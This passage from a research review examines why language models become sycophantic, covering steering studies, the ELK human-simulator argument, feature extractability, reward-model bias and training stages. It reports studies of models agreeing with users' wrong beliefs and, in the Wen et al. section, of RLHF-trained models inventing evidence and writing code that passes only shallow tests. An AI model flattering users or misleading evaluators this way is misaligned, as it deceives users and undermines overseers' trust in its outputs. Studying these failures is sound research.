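W = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

in which each term detects how much of the input lies along one direction (b) and writes a proportional amount along another (a). The numbers s give the strength of each term, starting with the largest. Noël reduced the strength of the dominant part of one MLP matrix in eleven chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

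In ten of the models, this cut sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening the same part raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral prompts. The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3. Noël had predicted from its weights that the method would fail there, because the model's tendency to comply is spread across many terms.

The largest effect probably didn't come from merely breaking the model. After a fall of 77 points, the model agrees with the user at most 23% of the time, while a model choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. The smaller effects could partly reflect general damage. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël reports that strong compression also affected other abilities, although Gemma-4-E2B became less sycophantic and better at reasoning.

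Noël chose the layer from the weights alone, without comparing prompts that contain different opinions. This makes the method easy to apply, but it doesn't show what the dominant part represents. That part can't record what a particular user thinks, because the weights are fixed before the user writes anything. At most, it affects how the model responds to users' opinions in general.

### A disposition to agree is not the user's belief

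Most of these studies steered the model's tendency to agree with the user. Steering its representation of the user's belief would have a different effect. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model tends to defer to users. The table shows which answer each type of steering should make more likely.

| User's stated view | Push towards agreeing | Push towards "the user thinks it is Melbourne" |
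|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Sydney | Melbourne |
| Canberra | Canberra | Melbourne |
| None | No particular city | Melbourne |

Baez and colleagues' vectors belong in the middle column. They came from disagreements on many subjects and also worked on other subjects, which a representation of one particular belief could not do. Their success shows that models have a steerable disposition to agree, but it provides no evidence about whether the user's belief is more prominent than the truth or influences the answer more.

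None of these studies steers a model's representations of the user's belief and of the truth under matched conditions. Genadi and colleagues come closest, since they steered the same model toward truthfulness and away from sycophancy, but their sycophancy direction represents deference rather than what the user believes. Zhu and colleagues steered representations of beliefs and facts in the same model, but the beliefs belonged to story characters and the questions were about those beliefs. Holmov and colleagues changed what a model inferred about its users, but only about traits such as income.

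A matched test would start with questions the model answers correctly when the user gives no opinion. For a question about Australia's capital, one steering vector would change the user's apparent belief from Sydney to Melbourne, and another would change which city the model treats as the capital. Both vectors should be differences between mean activations at the same layer and token, scaled to affect unrelated text equally. If the first vector changed the answer more, the user's belief would have the stronger influence at that point in the model.

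The test would be easiest to interpret for beliefs that the user only implies. When the prompt says "I think it's Sydney", later layers can read the word again, as Steele and colleagues found for characters' beliefs. Steering at one layer could then fail even though the model relies on the user's opinion, so researchers would need to steer at every later layer and token that can read the word.

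## Whether fine-tuning relies on whichever feature is easier to extract

A user's opinion that is easy to read from a model's activations will make the model sycophantic only if training tends to pick up whatever is easy to read. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) raised a concern about this kind of bias before anyone had measured it. It considered a model that people train by rewarding the answers they think are correct. Such a model might learn to report what it knows or to predict what a person would say.

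### Predicting what a person would say

In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a planned series of actions. A good forecast can depend on things the camera misses, such as a thief who tampers with the lens. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on cases they can judge themselves.

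Two different reporters would answer all of those training questions correctly. The "direct translator" reads the diamond's location from the predictor's activations and reports it. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the forecast video would conclude and reports that instead. If a thief takes the diamond and rigs the camera to keep showing it, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

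A single labelling mistake favours the simulator, because only the simulator reproduces it. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside and asked what happens with perfect labels. Both reporters then fit the data equally well, so the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. They assume that this will be the simpler reporter, which may be the simulator.

The second assumption is not obvious. A simulator needs a full model of how people reason, while a translator needs only a way to convert each human concept. But the translator gets more complex the further the predictor's concepts are from human ones, while the simulator's complexity depends only on people. A translator that has to get from atoms and fields to "diamond" could be more complicated than the simulator.

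Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising the reporter for relying on too much of the predictor's computation, but found a case where this backfires. Suppose a thief first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be safe is not yet determined. The reporter can therefore reduce its penalty by answering from what people will believe. Fewer activations may be enough to determine what a person will believe than to determine what is true. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposed solutions, uses the same counterexample against several of them.

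That is close to the idea that beliefs are easier to decode than facts, but it is a worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. Their counterexamples are good reasons not to trust a method, but they aren't evidence of what training usually finds.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a post about the same problem, points out that a human simulator reasons its way to an answer instead of looking it up in the predictor, and need not be trying to please anyone. With perfect labels, the post argues, "work out the answer" is probably a simpler objective than "predict what people think", which adds a step. Human biases in the labels favor the second objective. The post also mentions in passing that a predictor might already encode what people think in a form that is easier to translate than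 the facts. A reporter could then read off the belief without simulating anyone.

This last possibility is the one that resembles sycophancy, but the simulator predicts what the person judging the answer will think, whereas a sycophantic model repeats the view of the person who asked. These may be the same person if users rate their own conversations. If hired raters check the facts, a model that predicts their judgment will tell the truth.

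### How many counterexamples a model needs

Lovering and colleagues used small language models to test the first assumption, that training leads models to rely on features that are easy to extract. They started from a known failure of BERT, an early language model. After it was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because both contain the same words. In the training data, 90% of the pairs with such overlap were implications. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT with more than 90% accuracy, so the model had a better feature available than the one it used.

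Their experiments reduce this to two features. The target feature predicts the label perfectly, and the spurious feature usually occurs with it. Some training examples have both features and some have neither. The rest have only the spurious one, and their share is the counterexample rate:

counterexample rate = (examples with the spurious feature but not the target) / (all training examples)

For each pair of features, Lovering and colleagues also computed

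relative extractability = MDL(spurious) / MDL(target)

where MDL is the description length. A ratio above 1 means that the target is easier to extract. In the Sydney example, the target would be "this response is correct" and the spurious feature "this response agrees with the user". A counterexample would be a response that names Sydney to a user who believes it, with a label that marks the response as bad.

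In the first experiment, a small network classified 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was whether the number 2 occurred. When the target was whether the number 1 occurred, the ratio was about 1.3, and 200 counterexamples (0.1% of the sequences) were enough for the network to make no errors. When the target was whether the first number equalled the last, the ratio was 0.001, and the network still relied on the 2 when a large share of the training sequences were counterexamples.

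In the second experiment, pretrained models had to classify sentences as grammatical or not, using 20 sets of 2,000 sentences each. One target feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and one spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each set, Lovering and colleagues found the lowest counterexample rate at which a model classified sentences almost perfectly, and correlated that rate with the description lengths.

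| Model | Correlation with MDL of the target | Correlation with MDL of the spurious feature | Correlation with the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

The last column is negative throughout, so models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was relatively easy, and none for some of the easiest targets. BERT and T5 could learn every target, including the hard ones, when it was the only useful feature. The relationship is weakest in GPT-2, which is the most similar of the four models to current assistants.

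In BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, how easy the spurious feature was to extract predicted the result much better than how hard the target feature was to extract. For sycophancy, this would mean that how easy it is to detect agreement matters more than how hard it is to judge correctness. But the 20 sets were built around only three grammatical rules, so the targets may have varied too little to show an effect.

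### Extractable is not the same as linearly decodable

Lovering and colleagues measured description length by retraining the whole network on each feature, so their measure reflects how quickly fine-tuning can learn that feature. A linear probe is trained on fixed activations, so it can miss a feature that fine-tuning would learn quickly.

In large models, the accuracy of linear probes can differ a good deal from that of fine-tuned models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained models from the GPT-4 family on a range of language tasks with correct labels. Linear probes on the final activations averaged 72% accuracy, and fine-tuned models averaged 82%. A feature can also be easy to decode before a network has learned anything. In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, a linear classifier could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at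 least 98% accuracy, because that feature was a copy of one input value. A stated opinion is similarly available to a classifier because it appears in the prompt.

So near-perfect probes for stated beliefs don't by themselves show that agreement has a short description length. The relevant feature is also whether the response matches the opinion, not the opinion alone. Matching was the hardest target in the experiment with numbers, but that network had no pretraining. Pretraining exposes a language model to a great deal of repeated text, which probably makes it much easier for the model to check whether a response repeats the user's word.

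Retraining the whole network also makes the main result less surprising, because a network is likely to learn a feature quickly in competition with another if it learns that feature quickly in isolation. Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature. To test this, researchers would have to make a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning and check whether the model then relied on it more.

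### The same pattern with reinforcement learning

The training that makes assistants sycophantic often uses reinforcement learning rather than fine-tuning on labels. The model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on GPT-2 with this kind of training.

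Researchers gave a language model the beginnings of film reviews and rewarded it for continuing positively if the target feature was present in the prompt and negatively if it was absent. A separate model scored how positive the text was. In one task, the target feature was a rating above six out of ten at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating.

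With no counterexamples, the model earned more reward on test prompts that separated the two features when the target was relatively easy to extract. To do well on prompts that had only the spurious feature, the model needed no counterexamples for the easiest target, but it needed counterexample rates of 1%, 5% (the rating task) and 50% for three harder ones. The hardest target depended on counting spaces.

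The 50% figure probably overstates what the model learned. At that rate, half the training prompts have only the spurious feature, a quarter have both features and a quarter have neither, so the right continuation is negative for three-quarters of them. Cruz and colleagues report a sharp drop in reward on prompts with both features, and suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. A model that did this would score perfectly on the counterexamples without having learned to count spaces.

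The results on prompts with only the target feature are also a reason for caution. Training never included such prompts, and adding more counterexamples clearly improved performance on them only in the rating task. In the other tasks, the model may have learned to treat the spurious feature by itself as a special case. An assistant could similarly learn to correct the kinds of mistakes that appear in its training data while deferring to users on everything else.

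Cruz and colleagues also left out runs where the model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature. They argue that developers would discard such models too, but excluding these runs makes the trend look cleaner than it would with all of them included. Their main results come from the smallest GPT-2, tested on one pair of features at a time, with text inserted artificially into the prompts. They found a similar pattern in a larger GPT-2, which is still tiny by current standards.

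### Larger models

No study seems to have measured the description lengths of agreement and correctness in a large model and then trained it on preferences. The nearest large experiment is that of Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, who asked whether a strong model copies the errors of a weak supervisor. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They then computed

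gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct labels. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. It had learned something closer to the intended task than to predicting its supervisor's answers. It still copied some of the supervisor's errors, since its agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if greater ability mainly made imitation easier.

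Results were much worse for reward modelling, the task most relevant here. Students trained to predict which of several ChatGPT responses people preferred usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. When the student was far larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it started to fit the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues list the difference between this task and the others as an open question.

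They also ran an experiment close to the missing causal test. Before training the student on preferences, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and responses, without showing it which responses people preferred. This was meant to make the relevant features more salient, and it raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. The improvement fits the extractability hypothesis, but some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, so the student could also have learned new things from them.

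The experiment's results may be too optimistic a guide to sycophancy. Pretraining does little to teach GPT-4 what a much weaker model gets wrong, but it includes a vast amount of human text that teaches GPT-4 what people believe. Burns and colleagues raise this concern. Their preliminary tests suggest that students generalise better when the supervisor's errors are hard to imitate, and a mistake the user has stated is very easy to imitate.

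Newer studies cover other parts of the question. Canavan and colleagues found that most methods sorted political statements by leaning even when the prompt asked about correctness, but they prompted and probed Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning it. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It compared two versions of the training data, one with responses written by a single pair of models and the other with responses from a larger pool of models. The prompts and the difference in quality were the same, yet the accuracy with which the trained model ranked the pairs differed by about 27%. The paper attributes this to traces of which model wrote each response. Preference training evidently exploits shortcuts, but the model may have relied on this one because it was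 reliable rather than because it was easy to extract.

### When more data overturns a shortcut

Reliability and ease trade off against each other, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a formula for the trade. They treat a network as if it chose the rule that describes its training data in the fewest bits:

total cost = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example that the rule costs because its predictions are imperfect. A simple shortcut has a low L and a high D. With few examples, the fixed cost L dominates and the shortcut wins. A more complicated and more accurate rule takes over when

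N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell whether the handwritten digit in an image was small or large. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. A watermark at the edge of the image was more reliable, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use it. The team estimated L for each clue from how quickly a network learned that clue alone, then predicted how much data networks would need before switching from one clue to another. Across variations of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

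More data did not always help. It first led networks to switch from colour to the shape of the digit, which was the intended feature. With still more data, they switched to the watermark, which predicted the training labels better but would fail on images with new watermarks. So there can be a middle range in which a network has enough data to give up an easily extracted shortcut but not enough to learn one that is harder to extract.

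The networks were small and started from random weights. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining would lower L for features a model already represents, which would make the switch happen sooner. Each rule in the formula uses a single feature, whereas real networks can combine several and shift between them gradually.

### A thousand comparisons

A hypothetical preference dataset shows when ease of extraction could matter. Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons between a correct response and an incorrect one, and the user has stated an opinion in each. In 900 comparisons the user is right, so the correct response also agrees with the user, and raters always choose it. In the other 100 the user is wrong, so raters have to choose between the correct response and the one that agrees with the user.

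| Raters' choices when the user is wrong | Choices that correctness predicts | Choices that agreement predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 70 correct, 30 agreeing | 970 | 930 |
| 40 correct, 60 agreeing | 940 | 960 |

In the first case, correctness is the better predictor, but only by 40 choices in 1,000, so a model could still learn agreement if it is much easier to extract. In the second case, agreement is the better predictor, so a model would learn it even if both features were equally easy to extract. A bias toward easily extracted features is needed to explain sycophancy only if raters choose the correct response in more than 50 of the 100 conflicts.

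Marty and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how large the bias would have to be. Predicting 970 choices in 1,000 instead of 930 saves about 0.17 bits per comparison. If the rule "prefer the correct response" takes 500 more bits to describe than "prefer the response that agrees", the model would switch to correctness after about 2,900 comparisons. That is a small preference dataset, so more data would soon fix this kind of sycophancy. In the second case, agreement saves about 0.09 bits per comparison. If agreement is also the easier feature, the model would rely on it with any amount of data. If agreement takes 500 more bits to describe, as it might when users only imply their opinions, the model would rely on correctness at first and switch to agreement after about 5,900 comparisons, so more data would make it more sycophantic.

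These figures assume that the model can always tell which response is correct. If it can do so only 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters' choices, its judgment predicts about 923 choices in the first case, fewer than the 930 that agreement predicts. The problem is then a lack of knowledge rather than a preference for easy features, as in the earlier example of users who are right more often than the model. Either problem could cause a linear probe to score poorly on truth.

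A reward model can also use both features at once. Suppose it gives a points for correctness and c points for agreement, and raters choose the correct response 99% of the time when the user is right. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a + c is then ln(0.99 / 0.01), or 4.6. In the first case, a − c is ln(70 / 30), or 0.85, so correctness is worth 2.7 points and agreement 1.9. The correct response still scores higher when the user is wrong. But if every candidate response is wrong, the one that agrees with the user scores 1.9 points more.

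Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not change either weight. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general version of this point about DPO, with sycophancy as one example. In their analysis, a model relies on a spurious feature because that feature predicts the preferred response, either directly or through its correlation with features that matter. Both causes are properties of the training data, and neither requires the spurious feature to be easier to extract.

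Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in the spurious feature. For a user who believes that Australia's capital is Sydney, one tie would be "Sydney" against "Melbourne". Both are wrong, and only the first agrees. Training treats each response as the winner half the time, which pushes the model towards indifference with a strength proportional to

tanh(m / 2)

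where m is how much more reward the model currently gives one response than the other. A tie on which the model is already indifferent has no effect, so Moya and colleagues select the ties most likely to reduce the reliance. In language models, this worked about as well as choosing ties at random while using fewer of them. The winner of each tie has to be random, because raters who like agreement would tend to choose "Sydney".

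## What preference training rewards and what it changes inside the model

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, is the standard evidence that real raters tend to prefer agreement. People were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Both people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic responses.

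### What current reward models score highly

Favoring the user's answer is somewhat reasonable when a reward model can't identify the correct one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) excluded such cases in *One Bias After Another* by keeping only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion from the user. They then added a suggestion and checked how often the reward model favored it.

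| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The AllenAI model has a strong tendency to pick answers that agree with the user. But DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, picked correct suggestions only 60% of the time, although it had picked those same answers without any suggestion. The extra sentence therefore seems to have disturbed its scores in general.

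The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but start from different language models. Their rates for wrong suggestions range from 24% to 43%, and raters' tastes alone can't explain that spread. The smallest model has the highest rate, perhaps because it has more trouble judging correctness when the prompt contains a competing answer.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by deleting one difference-of-means direction from the reward models' last-layer activations. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer. For sycophancy, it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other harm, probably in part because users are often right.

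### How comparisons become a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues worked out when raters' preferences lead to a more sycophantic model. Their analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, so it doesn't account for some features being easier to learn from limited data.

Take a user who is wrong, one response that agrees and one that corrects the mistake. If raters choose the agreeing response with probability P, the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices when

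r(agreeing) − r(correcting) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

The difference is positive if P is above one half. When there are many possible responses, Shapira and colleagues average the right-hand side over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, each drawn from the model before preference training. If the Bradley–Terry model can fit the raters' choices exactly, agreeing responses get a higher reward on average if and only if this average is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the average has to exceed a margin that depends on the error.

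Winning most comparisons is not enough. Suppose raters choose an agreeing response 60% of the time against nine of ten equally likely corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is unusually clear. The agreeing response wins 54% of comparisons overall. The average is nevertheless

[9 × ln(0.6 / 0.4) + ln(0.01 / 0.99)] / 10 = −0.09

so the reward favours correction on average. One very persuasive correction can outweigh many slightly unpopular ones.

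### When optimisation raises agreement

Training then looks for a model π that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ starting model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. The best possible solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

π(y | x) = π_start(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

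Let p be the starting probability of agreeing with the user. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over agreeing responses, and m₀ its average over correcting ones. The probability of agreement then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

so agreement rises if m₁ is larger than m₀.

In the Sydney example, suppose the model can answer only "Sydney" or "Canberra". If 60% of raters choose "Sydney" when the user believes it, the reward for "Sydney" is ln 1.5, or 0.41, higher than the reward for "Canberra". Training then multiplies the odds of "Sydney" by 1.5 when β = 1, and by 1.5⁵, or 7.6, when β = 5.

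| Raters who choose "Sydney" | "Sydney" before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 27% | 66% |
| 40% | 20% | 14% | 3% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.75% |

If a modest majority of raters prefer the wrong answer, that is enough for training to turn a model that was usually right into one that is usually wrong. Even when 40% of raters wrongly choose "Sydney", training makes the model less sycophantic. The last row shows why sycophancy should be rarer on questions the model answers confidently, since p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

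Strong optimisation can also raise agreement even when correcting responses have the higher average reward. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and the tenth, an especially charming one, has a reward of 5. The average reward for agreeing responses is then 0.5. With β = 0.1, m₁ is 1.06 and m₀ is 1.11, so agreement falls. With β = 1, m₁ is 15.7 and m₀ is 2.7, so agreement rises because training makes the rare charming response much more likely.

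Shapira and colleagues tested how common such rewards are. For each factual question with a mistaken user, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of the prompts. When they then sampled several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, larger samples made the output more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. This was to be expected, because the same kind of score defined the groups and picked the responses. The 30–40% figure is more informative, because it means that corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts.

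### A minimal correction

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false view:

λ = max{0, (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀)}

For the first row of the Sydney table, λ is 0.41 at any β, which exactly cancels the raters' bias and leaves "Sydney" at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among models no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty gives the one closest to the result of ordinary training.

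The penalty is designed to stop training from adding sycophancy, but it doesn't remove any that was already there. It also requires someone to know which users are wrong and to detect agreement reliably, including agreement by selective framing. A developer who knew which users were wrong for every prompt could simply reward correct answers. The practical version uses a single penalty for all prompts, so it needs labels only for a training set. The paper does not test the penalty, but it cites earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward made the selected responses less sycophantic.

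### The user's belief and the rater's

A rater may prefer a response that agrees with the user because supporting the user seems polite, or because the rater shares the user's mistake and thinks the response is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes the prompt also rates the responses, since the rater then always holds the user's belief.

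The two can be separated by varying what the rater thinks. The user here always believes the capital is Sydney.

| Rater believes | Polite rater prefers | Rater who judges by own belief prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Sydney | Sydney |
| Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |
| Melbourne | Sydney | Melbourne |

If raters judge answers by their own beliefs, inferring what the user believes helps a model earn higher ratings only to the extent that users and raters make the same mistakes.

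Users seem to prefer agreement when they do the rating themselves. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which users rated sycophantic responses higher in quality and were more willing to return to the models that gave them. OpenAI withdrew a model update in 2025 and attributed the update's sycophancy partly to giving too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings.

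In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects raters' beliefs. They distinguish between an answer's correctness, its approval by a person with limited time, and the score that training maximises, which only approximates that approval. Their tasks were programming problems and two-choice questions about long stories. The prompts contained no user opinion, so a model could gain nothing by agreeing with the user.

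After training, the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task, and from 47% to 70% with one trained on general chat preferences. On the programming problems, it rose by 18 points. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the story, and to write programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tend to try.

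However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The reward models scored answers without access to the story, so they could not recognise a correct one. The model being trained was given only the beginning of the story, which in 86–88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer correctly.

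Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full text. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories short again, the model learned little beyond guessing, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

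The critique covers less than its title suggests, since it did not repeat the human evaluations, the experiment with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. On the programming task, it found only that the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. The original team replied that it had deliberately withheld the story because real raters often lack time to read a long source, although its paper had not mentioned this.

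I think the two results are more compatible than the dispute implies. Training made answers more persuasive when the reward could not depend on correctness, and more accurate when it could. Both outcomes followed what the reward measured, so explaining them doesn't require assuming that raters enjoy agreement or that some feature is especially easy to learn.

### The stage at which sycophancy appears

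Preference training usually comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. If raters' preferences are the main cause of sycophancy, most of it should appear after SFT. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open models whose developers had released a version from each training stage. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, how often it endorsed the user's opinion, and how often it protected the user's self-image, for example by validating bad behaviour.

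| Measure | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Endorses opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
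| Protects self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. SFT often had a larger effect. In OLMo 3, the biggest rise in endorsing opinions (11.7 points) came after preference training, in a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are given for answers that a program can check. Raters' preference for agreement is unlikely to have caused that rise.

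Yang and colleagues report that sycophancy after SFT was at least 92% of its level after preference training. This percentage understates the change for opinions, because a model with no bias would still agree 50% of the time. Preference training raised Tülu 3's agreement from 34.8 to 42.0 points above that neutral level, increasing its bias by about a fifth.

They also measured how strongly the training data activated a difference-of-means direction for sycophancy. SFT data and preference data scored about the same per example, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. But preference training learns from the difference between chosen and rejected responses, so the relevant measure is the gap between their scores, not their average. The chosen responses scored higher in all three model families, so the preferences favoured sycophancy as this direction measures it. The direction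 may partly measure warmth, because the highest-scoring texts often contained words such as "glad" and "fun".

Raters may also have influenced the SFT stage indirectly. Much of the SFT data came from more advanced models that had already gone through preference training, and a model that imitates their responses can pick up their sycophancy. The study can't show how much sycophancy came from this imitation.

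### Creating a signal or connecting one

Training could increase sycophancy by creating a new internal signal or by connecting an existing one to the output. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues compared base and chat versions of five model families in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026). They added seven kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggestion (such as "I think the answer is C"), an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, an example with a wrong label, and a made-up earlier answer by the assistant.

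They used questions that a model answered correctly without the cue. For each cue, they computed a difference-of-means direction between prompts where the model switched to the cued answer and prompts where it did not. On datasets left out of this calculation, the direction separated the two kinds of prompt with an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.82 across the chat models. Subtracting the direction restored 7–20% of the lost correct answers, compared with under 5% for a random direction.

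Base models seemed much less susceptible to the cue. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B switched to the cued answer 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for the chat version. Three other families showed the same pattern, but the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B switched more often than its chat version. In OLMo-2, the share of known answers that flipped rose from 5.3% to 57.7% during SFT, and the directions after SFT already had a mean cosine similarity of 0.83 with the final directions.

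Base models that rarely switch provide too few examples for a probe. The researchers therefore labelled each prompt by whether the chat model had switched, and probed the base model's activations on the same prompts. As a control, they repeated this with the cue removed, since the chat model might simply give in more on hard questions. Averaged over the four families other than Qwen, these were the AUROCs:

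| Cue | Base model, with cue | Base model, cue removed | Chat model, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Five other cues, average | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that training after pretraining largely shapes this susceptibility. But the labels record whether the chat model gave in, so a base model could represent the user's suggestion perfectly and still score near 0.5. The test therefore doesn't show that base models fail to represent the user's opinion, and the 0.70 for suggestions is some evidence that they already contain information related to giving in.

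In October 2026, three members of the same team revised the conclusion. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) points out that most base models answer few questions correctly in chat format, so they have few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, base models often gave in to cues. When the researchers compared base models with their further-trained versions in plain text, later training significantly reduced giving in for four of six families and increased it only in OLMo-2, from 33% to 43%. That increase was not significant when they scored the generated text.

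They also identified attention heads responsible for the switching. In three chat models, resetting eight heads to their values without the cue reversed 69–92% of the switched answers across four kinds of cue, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. When they copied the base model's query and output weights for the most important heads into the chat model, it switched answers about as often as before, so later training evidently hadn't built the behaviour into those weights.

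A model needs very little training to start giving in to cues in chat format. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a cue, the Llama base model gave in at least as often as a version given SFT on 939,000 examples. Putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question, with no further training, raised the rate from 22% to 69% on a set of questions where a chat model gives in. However, the lightly fine-tuned models answered fewer questions correctly without a cue than the full SFT model, so they may have been easier to sway.

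The final reinforcement learning stage then made cues more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons. In Tülu 3 and OLMo-2, the researchers swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved each version's susceptibility 61–73% of the way to the other's. This is good evidence that training connects existing information about the cue to the model's answer rather than creating that information, at least in multiple-choice tests. The same attention heads played only a modest role in free-form answers.

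The heads may be copying whichever option the prompt points to, rather than representing the user's belief. A user's opinion would then be one cue among several. The heads also respond to irrelevant facts and mislabelled examples, which express no opinion. Gemma-2-2b even followed a user who wrote "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" before naming an option. It chose that option on 71% of questions, compared with 14% without a cue. The July study found that different cues have different directions, which is compatible with this explanation because the same heads can write in several directions.

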